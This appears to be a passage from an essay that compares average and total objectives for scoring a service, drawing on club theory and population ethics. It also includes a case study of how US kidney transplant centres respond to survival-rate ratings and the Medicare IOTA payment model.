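
Cooperatives can also raise income per member without anyone losing a job, by hiring people who never become members. Suppose the firm in the example has 156 workers and sells at 25. If all of them are members, each earns 1.36. If 64 are members and the firm hires the other 92 at a wage of 1, each member earns 1.88. A single member with 155 employees would earn about 57. Putterman describes a theory that successful cooperatives replace retiring members with hired workers until one proprietor is left. Few have done exactly that, though some plywood workers sold their firm and became employees of the new owners. Delbono and colleagues say that large cooperatives often replace departing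 members with non-members, and that in Italy about 70% of the workers in such firms are members. They also see reasons to expect cooperatives to protect members better than hired workers in a downturn.

### The dispute over the size of a club

James Buchanan's 1965 article *An Economic Theory of Clubs* is about how many people should share something like a swimming pool. More members lower the cost for each, and a pool of any given size has a best number of members (Essential Scholars 2023), because too many would crowd it. McNutt (1998), in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, lists the main simplifying assumptions: everyone has the same tastes, members split the cost equally, and keeping people out costs nothing. Buchanan worked out the best pool size and the best number of members together, but the dispute that followed is easier to understand if the pool's size is fixed.

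Suppose the pool costs 360 a season. Using it is worth 20 to each member, less 0.1 for every person in the club. With n members, the net benefit to each is:

20 − n/10 − 360/n

| Members | Net benefit per member | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 8 | 480 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 600 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 640 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 |

Benefit per member is highest with 60 members, and total benefit is highest with 100. Buchanan's method would choose 60. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng objected to this in *The economic theory of clubs* (1973). In McNutt's account, he argued that Buchanan had maximised average net benefits when the aim should be to maximise total net benefits. Under Ng's condition, a person belongs in the club if their own benefit exceeds the total loss they cause the other members. When there are 60 members, a newcomer gains about 14 from using the pool and reduces the others'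 combined benefit by 6 through crowding, so the club should grow. At 100 members both amounts are about 10, so it should stop growing. The price of the pool doesn't affect this comparison because it stays the same whoever joins.

In *Pareto Optimum Allocations in the Economy with Clubs*, Takekuma proves a version of this condition for an economy with one club. If nobody can gain without someone else losing, no member would give up their place for a payment equal to the crowding cost they impose, and no outsider would pay that much to get in.

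Whether 60 or 100 is the better size depends on what the people left out can do. Say 120 people want to swim. If they can build a second pool, two clubs of 60 produce a total benefit of 960. A club of 100 would leave out 20 people, who would get nothing from a pool of their own, so the total would be 640. But if there is land for just one pool, a club of 100 is better, because it produces 640 and a club of 60 produces 480.

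A second pool doesn't always help. With 80 people, a club of 60 leaves out 20, who again gain nothing by building their own. One club of all 80 would have a total benefit of 600, more than the 560 from two clubs of 40. But the 60 members would each lose 0.5 by letting in the other 20, who would each gain 7.5.

According to Berglas and Pines (1981), in *Clubs, Local Public Goods and Transportation Models*, the problem disappears if the population divides into a whole number of clubs of the size that is best per member. A system of prices can then lead people to the best outcome overall. Brennan and Flowers (1980) find Buchanan's answer essentially right when the population is large compared with a club. They think Ng's criticism is more apt when the best club is large relative to the population, but strictly valid only in one special case.

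Part of the dispute was about which total Ng had maximised. According to McNutt, critics including Helpman and Hillman (1977), in *Two Remarks on Optimal Club Size*, questioned whether it was the total for a single club. Maximising that total would be a mistake for the 120 swimmers with room for two pools, because it would put 100 of them in one pool. Ng (1981), in *All "NG" Up On Clubs?*, replied that the total was meant to cover the whole population. If so, Ng should also favour two clubs of 60, and should disagree with Buchanan only when some people have no good club to go to.

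Buchanan may not have wanted to maximise any total. In *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea of clubs, Marciano (2021) argues that Buchanan developed it as an alternative to *social welfare functions*, formulas that rank outcomes for a whole society. Buchanan thought such formulas imposed an observer's values, and preferred arrangements that people would willingly pay for. His view gives a reason to respect an agreement among members, but it doesn't settle what they owe to someone they turn away.

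### The outside-option test

The cooperative and the swimming pool both raise the question of how a person fares without the service. Let x be a person's well-being if the service takes them, and r their well-being if it does not, which is their outside option. Adding up over everyone, inside and outside, gives:

sum of x over those served + sum of r over those not served

= sum of r over everyone + sum of (x − r) over those served

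Changing who is served doesn't change the sum of r over everyone. So if nobody else is affected, serving a person raises total well-being only if their score x is greater than their outside option r. This is the *outside-option test*. If the person's arrival changes existing members' total score by E, the test becomes x + E > r.

The 61st swimmer adds about 8 to the club's total benefit, after allowing for the crowding they cause. If they could get 8 from another club of 60, admitting them here gains nothing. If they would otherwise have no pool, the gain is 8. The right club size is therefore the one that maximises benefit per member when outsiders can do as well elsewhere, and the one that maximises the club's total benefit when they would otherwise get nothing.

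The cooperative falls between these extremes. At a price of 25, with a wage of 1 available elsewhere, the possible sizes compare as follows:

| Workers | Income per worker | Total income | Total gain over working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56 | 100 | 36 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 50 |
| 156 | 1.36 | 212 | 56 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0 |

Maximising average income stops at 64 workers, which is too few. Maximising total income goes to at least 400, since every extra worker adds to revenue, but at that size nobody is better off than they would be elsewhere. The largest gain comes at about 156. The conventional firm chose this size because the wage it pays equals what its workers could earn elsewhere. The firm's owner then gets all of the gain, and the test does not measure whether that is fair.

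People's outside options usually differ, so no single critical level works for everyone. Suppose a health coach's users have a mean well-being of 6, and the owner separately considers three applicants, none of whom would affect the existing users.

| Applicant | Served | Unserved | Gain from service | Raises the average? | Raises the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no other help | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
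| Would give up a good physiotherapist | 7 | 8 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| In severe pain | −2 | −6 | 4 | No | No |

An owner maximising the average would make the wrong decision about all three people. An owner maximising the total would rightly accept the person with no other help, but would wrongly accept the physiotherapist's patient and turn away the person in severe pain, who has the most to gain.

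Letting people decide whether to join solves some of this. Fraser and Hollander (1990), in *On Membership in Clubs*, criticise earlier models in which a government assigns people to a club, and build one in which people join only if they expect to be better off. The physiotherapist's patient would stay away if they could foresee the result. But free choice doesn't help people the owner refuses, and people who join may ignore the harm they do to others. In the cooperative, a worker who can earn 1 elsewhere would join as the 300th member for an income of 1.11, although by then each newcomer adds only about 0.72 to revenue. People may also use a product they would prefer did not exist, because everyone else is using it.

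The owner could instead score each user by x − r, their gain from the service. The sum of these gains passes the outside-option test as long as users don't affect each other. The average still fails the test, because a newcomer who gains 3 lowers it when existing users gain 5 on average.

Outside options also matter when places are scarce. Suppose the coach has one place left and two applicants. The first would have a well-being of 9 with the coach and 8 without it, and the second would have 4 with it and 1 without it. Both the average and the sum over the people served favour the first applicant, but the place would raise the second's well-being by 3 and the first's by only 1.

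## How far the parallel with average and total utilitarianism goes

When the coach had one place left, both objectives favoured the applicant who would gain 1 over the applicant who would gain 3. Average and total utilitarianism would both favour the one who would gain 3, because they also count the person who is turned away. So the objectives can conflict with the moral views they resemble, even though the admission tests look the same. Some of the objections and replies from decades of philosophical debate about those views apply to a service, but others make sense only when the question is who should exist.

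### Killing people below the average

The best-known objection to average utilitarianism, noted earlier, is that it favours killing people whose happiness is below the average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, answers that this depends on whether a utilitarian averages happiness first across people or first across time. The order can change an average but not a total.

One method averages happiness over everyone alive at each moment, then adds up those averages over time. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where no one today gets more than 10. One person gets 900. This person has a wonderful life, but it lowers the average at every moment, so this method implies that killing them would be better.

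The other method, like the lifetime version that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson use, adds up the happiness in each life, then averages over all the lives ever lived. Under this method, killing the person at 900 makes things worse, because it shortens a life that still counts. Derek Parfit made a similar point in an unpublished draft of 1973. McMahan (1981) reports in *Problems of Population Theory* that Parfit thought the killing objection wrongly assumed that only the survivors matter.

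A different problem with averaging over whole lives is that it can count against births even when the new lives would be very good. Suppose that lives so far have averaged 100,000 units, but a change in the climate means that all future lives will contain 90,000. Each new life would lower the average, so on this view it would be better to let humanity die out, even though the best lives today contain only 1,000 units on Hurka's scale. The moment-by-moment view avoids this result because its sum is much larger if the future is full of happy people than if it is empty.

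Hurka also asks why anyone should average over people but add over time, since the two problems have the same form. Averaging over both would be more consistent but give worse results. If we average within each life and then across lives, someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units every year and can expect 900 a year from now on should die now, because more years would lower their life's average.

In a later paper, Hurka replied that any principle about population needs separate rules against killing. The blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) objects that someone who obeyed those rules could still hope for lightning to strike people whose lives were happy but below average. The post favors averaging over whole lives, so that an early death counts as a loss whatever caused it.

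Likewise, a rule against removing users would not stop a health coach's average from rising when dissatisfied users leave on their own. That would be a bad reason for the score to improve, even though the owner had broken no rule.

### Current users or everyone who ever enrolled

A monthly average over current users works like Hurka's moment-by-moment view. Suppose four users each get a benefit of 10 a month from the coach and a fifth gets 9. The monthly average is 9.8, and it rises to 10 if the fifth user leaves.

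The owner could instead add up each person's benefit over the year and average over everyone who ever enrolled. The four users get 120 each and the fifth gets 108, for an average of 117.6. If the fifth leaves after six months, that person's total is 54, and the average falls to 106.8. Averaging this way gives the owner a reason to keep anyone who is still benefiting.

This average also discourages new enrolments. Someone who joins in July and gets 10 a month has a total of 60 by December, which brings the average down to 108. The newcomer is served as well as anyone else but has had less time to benefit. Comparing everyone over their first twelve months would remove that unfairness, but a newcomer who gets 9 a month would still lower the average, like the future people in Hurka's example.

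Another possible repair is to divide each person's benefit by the number of months they used the coach. Someone who gets 10 a month for the first half of a year and 9 a month for the second would score 9.5 by staying all year and 10 by leaving halfway. An owner could raise this average by losing people after their best months, who for a health coach might be those who have reached their goal and now need only occasional advice.

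| Order of averaging | Problem in population ethics | Problem for a service |
|---|---|---|
| Average at each moment, then add over time | Favours early death for people below the average | Rewards losing current users below the average |
| Add within each life, then average over lives | Favours ending births if future lives would be below the past average | Rewards refusing people who would benefit less than past users |
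| Average within each life, then over lives | Favours death for people past their best years, and can favour ending births | Rewards losing users past their best months, and can reward refusing new ones |
| Average at each moment, then over time | Favours early death for people below the average, and can favour ending births | Rewards losing users below the average, and closing if future months would be worse than past ones |

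For a service, keeping former users in the average is probably still an improvement. It removes the reward for driving away people who are benefiting, and an owner can deal with enrolment separately, for example by setting a minimum number of new users.

### The welfare of ancient Egyptians

If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well people lived in the distant past. McMahan raised this objection with the Stone Age as his example. Parfit's later version, about the ancient Egyptians, became the standard one.

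Suppose ten billion people lived in the past with an average well-being of 40, and ten billion live now with an average of 60. The overall average is 50, so adding a child at 55 raises it. If archaeologists then discover that people in the past also averaged 60, adding the same child lowers the overall average. It is hard to see why the discovery should matter to the parents.

McMahan also shows that including more people in the average can reverse a choice between two groups. Suppose we know the well-being of 10,000 living people, all at 1, and we can create either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller one to 5.45, so the smaller group is better. Now suppose we also learn about a million people in the past, all at 1. The averages become 1.36 and 1.05, and the larger group is better. When there are many unaffected people,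 the average behaves much as a sum with a critical level does, and here that level is 1.

A service could get the same reversal by changing which accounts it includes in its average. If it includes only open accounts, recruiting a few delighted users might give the highest average. If it also includes ten years of closed accounts with low scores, recruiting many users who are only fairly satisfied might raise the average more.

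Even if an average leaves out the past, strangers still affect it. Whether an applicant in Lisbon would raise the coach's average depends on how satisfied its users in Osaka are, even if the applicant never meets them. McMahan allows that comparing people with others alive at the same time might matter for equality. But an average is a poor way to promote equality, because it can rise when the worst-off people leave.

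### The Sadistic and Repugnant Conclusions

*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) defines the *Sadistic Conclusion* as the claim that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, when the people already there are unaffected. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives a small example in which ten people each have welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. Average utilitarianism therefore prefers adding one person whose life is worse than nothing to adding two whose lives are worth living.

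Neither addition raises the average, so an owner maximising the average would refuse all three people if possible. The conclusion matters when refusal is impossible. If an insurer required the coach to accept either the one person it harms or the two people it helps a little, the owner would choose the person it harms.

Total utilitarianism gets this case right, since two people at 1 add to the total and one person at −1 subtracts from it. Its main difficulty is Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*, which says that for any population of very happy people, a much larger population counts as better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of one trillion, so two trillion people at 1 have twice as much. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, suggests that such a life might consist of working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

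Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, describes two of their arguments. One is that people cannot intuitively grasp such large numbers, so their feelings about the case are unreliable. The other is that lives barely worth living may not be much worse than most actual lives, which also mix pleasures and hardships.

McMahan replies that R. I. Sikora's version of the second argument misses the point. The objection is to ranking the huge population above one in which everybody flourishes, and a person can object to that without thinking that life in the huge population would be terrible. Sikora and L. W. Sumner also argued that total utilitarianism would not recommend such growth in practice. McMahan doubts this and adds that a utilitarian ought to regret being unable to increase total happiness by adding people.

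Compromises between the two views have had trouble with the same cases. Yew-Kwang Ng, the economist who criticised Buchanan's theory of clubs, proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. In Arrhenius's example, the first person adds 1 to this number, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on. If the population starts with one person at 100, adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a value of about 92 (34 × 2.71). Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a value of about 94 (49.5 × 1.9). Ng's view therefore ranks adding the person at −1 above adding the two people at 1, so it too implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

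A fixed critical level above zero does no better. With a critical level of 5, adding two people at 1 contributes −8 and adding one person at −1 contributes −6, so adding the person at −1 counts as the better option.

These are examples of a general difficulty. *Revisiting variable value population principles* proves that, in a large class of views satisfying a fairly mild mathematical condition, any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius proves a related theorem that any view that ranks populations by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications.

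An objection to average utilitarianism does not settle the matter if every view has some unwelcome implication. Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, points out that seemingly every theory of population ethics has one. He argues that we should accept average utilitarianism, despite a near consensus that it is absurd. Grill, who accepts only part of the view, explains its appeal by noting that a high total may only mean that there are very many people, whereas a high average means that many of them must have very good lives.

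McMahan also defends the average view against Sumner's objection that it unfairly favors Smith, who exists, over Jones, who might come into existence, when either could receive the same amount of happiness. McMahan answers that if Jones never exists, the choice does not affect Jones, so there is nobody to treat unfairly.

A more recent objection concerns uncertainty about how many people exist. Tarsney argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that a tiny probability of being the only person in the world can dominate an average utilitarian's decisions. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that you are alone, and that otherwise there are ten billion people. An extra unit of welfare for you raises the average by one unit if you are alone and by a ten-billionth of a unit if you are not. In expectation, a unit for you is then worth about ten thousand times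 as much as a unit for anyone else. The forum post *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney* defends the view against this result. An owner who knows how many users the coach has does not face the problem.

### A sum of averages

Grill tries to keep the appeal of averages without making the distant past relevant. The proposal is to group lives by the year in which they begin, average the lifetime well-being of each group, and add the averages:

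V = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

Here a₁ is the average for people whose lives begin in the first year, a₂ the average for the second year, and so on. A year with no births adds zero, but Grill suggests smoothing the averages over about thirty years so that one empty year makes little difference. Ancient Egyptians affect only the averages for their own time. A longer future is better as long as the averages are positive, so the view no longer favours extinction when future lives would be slightly worse than past ones.

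Grill groups people by birth because other methods bring back the objection about early death. Suppose we average lifetime well-being across everyone alive in each year, then add up the yearly averages. One person lives to 80 with lifetime well-being of 90. Another can live to 80 with well-being of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of the 80 years, for a sum of 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for ten years, for a sum of 5,730. The early death counts as an improvement although it made that person's life worse. Grouping by year of birth avoids this because people stay in their group's average no matter when they die.

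A service could copy this by grouping users by the month they joined and following everyone in the group, including those who quit. This would remove the reward for losing people who benefit, but not the reward for being selective about who joins.

The sum of averages has a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that involves time instead of the number of people, which Hurka had noticed in a similar view. On this view, five million years with everyone at a welfare level of 1,000 is only as good as five billion years with everyone at 1. Grill is willing to accept this, but also suggests giving extra weight to high averages.

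Another objection is that the view assigns no value to population size, so a single happy person in each generation could be as good as billions. Grill replies that a larger population may be better for other reasons, such as its culture and diversity, and that we could separately value having enough people.

Grill also limits the view to future people with positive well-being. It seems reasonable to hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives without hoping that there will be many of them. But a benefit to someone alive today should not be worth half as much just because the population is twice as large. If that is right, averaging is least suitable for a service's users and applicants, because they already exist.

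Tarsney and colleagues argue that the proposal does not really escape the Egyptian objection. Someone in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child would have to consider Egyptians alive at the time, although neither society knew the other existed. The same would go for aliens in distant galaxies. Relativity also creates a problem, because it implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant births came first. A ranking that depends on the timing of births could then differ between observers.

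### When everyone loses and both averages rise

Tarsney and colleagues consider a different problem decisive. Their example has three people, i, j and k. In outcome B, j is born later than in outcome A, and each of the three has one unit less lifetime welfare.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
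| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of the averages | 37 | 45 |

Everyone is worse off in B, but both group averages are higher. The move alone raises both averages, as it did when the member at 6 changed groups earlier. Here it raises each by 5, which more than offsets the one unit everyone loses. Average and total utilitarianism both rank A higher, because the average over all three people falls from 21 in A to 20 in B, and the total from 63 to 60.

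The sum of separate groups' averages equals the ordinary average if everyone is in one group, and the ordinary total if each person is a group of their own. Tarsney and colleagues argue that on any view in between, adding up the averages can make a change count as an improvement even though it leaves everyone worse off, provided the same person can belong to different groups in different outcomes.

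The lung cancer study by Feinstein and colleagues is a real case of this effect. Patients first treated in 1977 had higher six-month survival rates than those treated between 1953 and 1964 at the same institutions, both overall and in each of the three main stages. Reclassifying patients whose cancer had spread without symptoms raised the rates within stages. It cannot explain the overall rise, because moving patients between stages leaves the overall rate unchanged, as *Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks* points out. Feinstein and colleagues also found that survival was measured from a more favourable starting point in the later group.

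More thorough testing may still have this effect. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews an accreditation rule about how many groups of lymph nodes surgeons must sample when they remove a lung cancer. One study in the review covered 16,800 patients with no cancer found in their nodes. Patients lived longer if doctors had examined more nodes, up to about 11 to 16. The researchers attributed this to fewer staging errors rather than to any benefit from removing the nodes. A more careful search would have moved patients with hidden cancer out of this group.

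Suppose a company runs a premium coach and a basic one, and pays each team according to the average score of its own users. The premium coach has two users, at 21 and 31, and the basic coach has one, at 11. If the company moves the user at 21 to the basic coach and cuts the quality of both, the scores could change as they do in the table. Both teams would earn a bonus even though all three users would be worse off. The average over all three users, however, would fall from 21 to 20.

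That solution works only if one organisation can see all the scores. If two companies run the coaches, each can correctly report that its average has risen. A regulator would have to follow the same people across both services to discover that nobody had benefited.

### Where the parallel breaks

People who lose access to a service still exist, so average utilitarianism counts their well-being, but an average over current users leaves it out. Suppose the five members from the earlier example have overall well-being of 9, 8, 6, 3 and −1. The owner removes the member at −1, who then falls to −6 without the coach's help.

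| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 5 | 6.5 |
| Sum over users | 25 | 26 |
| Average over all five people | 5 | 4 |
| Sum over all five people | 25 | 20 |

The removal is an improvement under both objectives but a loss under both average and total utilitarianism. The two moral views agree because the population stays at five no matter who uses the coach. Their disagreements about adding and removing people therefore do not arise, and both views amount to the outside-option test.

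The names can mislead in another way. Suppose everyone the coach does not serve has zero well-being. The sum over users then equals the total for the whole population, so the summed objective agrees with total utilitarianism. Because that population is fixed, the summed objective also agrees with average utilitarianism. The per-user average can still disagree with both.

The per-user average would match average utilitarianism in general only if the people outside the service did not exist. McMahan's defence of the average view depends on this condition, because Jones misses nothing by never being born. But if Jones applies for a health coach and the owner refuses, Jones exists and may miss a great deal. So even if Pressman is right that average utilitarianism is the best theory of population, that would not justify scoring a service by its average user.

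The killing objection also changes, because leaving a coach is usually much less serious than dying, and someone who leaves for a better coach may gain by it. Counting whole lives answers the original objection because death normally reduces the happiness in a life. To copy that remedy fully, a service's owner would have to know how people fared after they left. An owner who recorded only the benefit people received from the coach would count someone who found a better one as a loss, and would miss any harm that continued after people quit.

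Maximising total engagement is not total utilitarianism either, unless engagement measures welfare. Suppose someone would benefit most from using the coach for one hour a week, but its reminders keep them using it for three. The extra two hours raise the total even though they leave the person worse off. Hours also cannot be negative, so a person whom the coach harms still adds to the total, whereas a total utilitarian would subtract the harm.

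This also weakens the defence of very large totals. People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can argue that each additional life contains a little more good than bad. To make a similar argument, an owner who adds a million people who each use the system for a few minutes would need evidence that those minutes did them any good.

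## Hospitals, health plans and schools judged by averages

Kidney transplant centres in the United States have been rated for decades by an average over the patients they treat, and they have considerable control over who those patients are. Each centre decides which patients to put on its waiting list, which to remove, and which donated kidneys to accept.

Regulators mainly judged transplant centres by one-year survival, the share of patients still alive, and of transplanted kidneys still working, a year after the operation. Chan and Roth (2024), in *Regulation of Organ Transplantation and Procurement*, point out that this measure covers only the transplants a centre performs, not what happens to the patients it declines.

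Suppose a centre performs 200 transplants and 190 of the kidneys still work after a year, a rate of 95%. If it also treats 20 sicker patients, each with an 85% chance of success, and 17 of those transplants succeed, its rate falls to 94.1%, although 17 more people have a working kidney. Without a transplant, these patients would usually be on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. According to Schold (2014), in *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation*, the typical candidate lives longer with a transplant than on dialysis, and patients with several other illnesses benefit too.

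Although kidneys are scarce, a refused kidney often goes to nobody rather than to someone who would benefit more. According to AIR's *The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Evaluation* (2026), about a third of recovered, transplantable kidneys are discarded.

### What centres did after a poor rating

In 2007 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme Medicare, tied its funding of transplant centres to their survival rates. A centre that lost this funding would probably have to close. The number of US kidney transplants had risen every year from 1989 to 2006, when it reached 17,095. It then stopped growing, while the number of candidates kept rising. The timing is consistent with the rule having made centres cautious, but other factors could also have held back transplants after 2006, and Schold considers the rule's effect on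 the national total unclear.

Comparing centres with each other is more informative. Schold cites a national study in which centres with poor ratings significantly reduced their transplant volumes on average, while other centres kept growing. The poorly rated centres may have turned away risky patients, but a poor rating might also put off patients and the doctors who refer them, and a centre with real problems might be right to slow down while it fixes them.

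Removals from the waiting list are a more direct measure of whether transplant centres change whom they serve. Schold and other researchers studied 315,796 people who were on the kidney waiting list between 2007 and 2014. As Medical Xpress' *Does greater scrutiny of transplant centers create disparities for the sickest patients?* (2016) reports, centres with low ratings removed candidates at a rate about 60% higher than other centres, after adjustment for the candidates' demographic and clinical characteristics. The people they removed were significantly less likely to die afterwards than those removed by other centres, so the higher rate probably wasn't due to sicker patients whom the adjustment missed. The low-rated centres seem to have removed people whom other centres would have kept.

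That is fairly strong evidence that a poor rating changed who stayed on the list, but it doesn't quite prove that centres excluded patients deliberately. A centre under review might also update its list by removing people who had moved away or lost interest, and they would tend to be healthier than the patients usually removed.

### Why risk adjustment may not reassure a centre

The survival standard was risk-adjusted, which should have weakened the incentive to avoid sick patients. Regulators compare a centre's failures with the number that a statistical model predicts from the characteristics of its patients and donors. Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*, give a recent version of the ratio:

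R = (observed failures + 2) / (expected failures + 2)

Suppose a centre has had 12 failures and the model expected 8, so R is (12 + 2)/(8 + 2), or 1.4. Taking a patient whose predicted risk of failure is e and whose true risk is q lowers R on average if q is less than 1.4e. A very sick patient with a predicted and true risk of 20% would improve the ratio slightly, from 1.4 to about 1.39. If the model is accurate, a badly rated centre would gain by treating such people, so its rating gives it no reason to refuse them.

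The centre does have a reason to refuse if its doctors can see a danger that the model leaves out. If the true risk is 40% and the model predicts 20%, taking the patient raises the expected ratio to 1.41. Chance also matters, because one more failure would take R to 1.47, and a centre close to triggering a review may give that possibility more weight than a small average improvement. Schold notes that refusing risky candidates may not improve a centre's risk-adjusted rating, but those candidates still lose the chance of a transplant.

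In July 2022 the network that oversees US transplantation replaced the one-year measure with two others, one for the first 90 days and one for the rest of the year. Malamon and colleagues found that 52 programmes had a ratio above 1.75 by the old measure in spring 2022, compared with 70 and 30 by the two new ones. They expect the change to lead to more reviews and more caution, but they did not study how centres responded.

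### A laboratory test and a contrary result

A laboratory experiment can rule out explanations such as staff shortages. Chan and Roth had pairs of people play a game over several rounds, with one player acting as a transplant centre and the other as an organ procurement organisation, which recovers kidneys from donors. Under rules that imitated the real ones, the players acting as centres declined some transplants that would have helped the patient, and those acting as procurement organisations recovered only the best kidneys. The players excluded patients and kidneys deliberately in response to a score, although they were not making decisions about real patients.

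Data on liver transplants give less support to the idea that programmes achieve high survival rates by avoiding risky organs. Brown, Waits and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs*, compared 114 programmes that performed 44,554 transplants between 2014 and 2019. The quarter of programmes that used the fewest risky organs averaged about 6 per 100 transplants and had one-year survival of 90.1%. The quarter that used the most averaged 27 per 100 and had one-year survival of 89.6%, which was not significantly different. Survival was also unrelated to the death rate on a programme's waiting list.

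The study therefore found little sign of the expected trade-off when it compared programmes. But it could not follow what an individual programme did after a bad rating, and it did not adjust survival rates for each patient's health. Skilled programmes may accept risky organs more often because they get good results with them, which would hide the trade-off.

### Scoring the waiting list as well

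A regulator could try to solve the problem by also scoring centres on patients who are still waiting, but centres also control who is on the waiting list. In December 2021 the transplant network approved a new measure of deaths among waiting patients. Ross-Driscoll, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Association of a new waitlist mortality metric with likelihood of delisting*, compared kidney candidates in about the 18 months before approval with those in the three years after.

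The rate at which centres removed people as too sick for a transplant rose by 25%, and the rate for "other" reasons rose by 34%. Deaths among people on the list fell by 20%, and the transplant rate rose by 9%. Some of the fall in deaths may come from removing the patients closest to death. Such removals could also improve a centre's rating if the measure stops counting people once they leave the list.

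The study shows that the mix of people on the list changed, and deliberate exclusion is one possible cause. It has no comparison group of centres that weren't subject to the new measure. The earlier period was also during the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed many people with kidney failure, so deaths on the list might have fallen anyway. Removals rose most among Black candidates and among people with insurance other than private cover, Medicare or Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes). If the measure caused this pattern, improving the average harmed these groups more than others.

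### Paying hospitals to do more transplants

Medicare has now given some hospitals a strong incentive in the other direction. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model began on 1 July 2025 and will run for six years. CMS randomly selected half of the country's donation service areas, the districts used to organise organ recovery. Every eligible transplant hospital in those areas must take part, 103 in all according to a letter from the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). Hospitals in the other half serve as a comparison group (CMS, *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*).

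Each hospital gets a score out of 100:

- Up to 60 points depend on how many transplants it performs compared with a target. The target is its own average over earlier years, increased in line with national growth.
- Up to 20 points depend on how often it accepts the organs it is offered, compared with what a model predicts.
- Up to 20 points depend on graft survival, the share of kidneys transplanted since the model began that still work. CMS ranks hospitals nationally on this.

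CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Financial Factsheet* sets out the payments. For a score above 60:

Medicare pays $15,000 × (score − 60) / 40 for each Medicare transplant

For a score below 40, from the second year on:

The hospital pays $2,000 × (40 − score) / 40 for each Medicare transplant

Scores in between bring no payment in either direction. Doing more transplants raises a centre's score, and the payment is also multiplied by the number of transplants. In the earlier example, the 20 sicker patients lowered the centre's survival rate from 95% to 94.1%. Under IOTA they would also increase its number of transplants by 10%, which counts towards the largest part of its score.

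The survival average still affects the payment, and now affects it more than it did at first. A rule CMS published on 1 June 2026 changed how many points each survival rank earns. The table applies the old and new scales to the factsheet's two example hospitals, assuming nothing else about them changes.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants compared with target | 115% (50 points) | 75% (10 points) |
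| Organ acceptance | 10 points | 15 points |
| Survival rank | 74th percentile | 15th percentile |
| Survival points, old scale | 18 | 12 |
| Total and payment, old scale | 78, receives $6,750 per transplant | 37, owes $150 per transplant |
| Survival points, new scale | 15 | 5 |
| Total and payment, new scale | 75, receives $5,625 per transplant | 30, owes $500 per transplant |

The gap between the two hospitals' survival points grows from 6 to 10. If Hospital A performs 100 Medicare transplants a year, losing three points costs it $112,500. It would need to perform 20 more Medicare transplants to make up that money, assuming the extra transplants did not also raise its score.

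By itself, this change would give hospitals more reason to avoid patients who might do badly. The same rule introduced risk adjustment for graft survival, which the first year's score had lacked. CMS also removed most multi-organ transplants from the survival measure, according to its *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*. These transplants usually have more complicated results, and hospitals no longer risk their survival score by performing them.

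Under the new rule, a hospital's payment also depends on transplants for people in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Previously, these patients counted towards the hospital's score, but its payment was multiplied only by transplants for people in traditional Medicare. This matters because about 52% of dialysis patients were in Medicare Advantage by the end of 2023, according to McNulty (2026), in *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care*. CMS (2026) considered cutting the maximum payment to $10,000 at the same time but kept it at $15,000 after hearing objections.

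Hospitals must also tell Medicare patients within 10 days if a change in their waiting-list status means they can no longer receive organ offers. They must give the reason, explain how the patient can become active again, and inform the dialysis clinic and kidney specialist. This makes it harder to drop a patient without the patient knowing. The rule exempts military and veterans' hospitals, and raises the minimum for taking part from 11 to 15 transplants a year.

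### First results from the new incentive

The first results suggest that hospitals responded. McNulty reports an analysis that Syed Ali Husain, a transplant physician, presented at a conference in October 2026. In the first nine months, transplants rose by 5% at 97 participating centres and fell by 3% at 80 others. Because areas were selected at random, it is less likely that transplant numbers in the two groups were already following different trends. But the centres draw on an overlapping supply of kidneys, so participating centres may have used some kidneys that would otherwise have gone to the others. If all the centres were the same size, the combined increase would be about 1.4%. The reported results also don't show whether the extra transplants went to patients whom centres would previously have refused, or how well those patients did. AIR is conducting the official evaluation.

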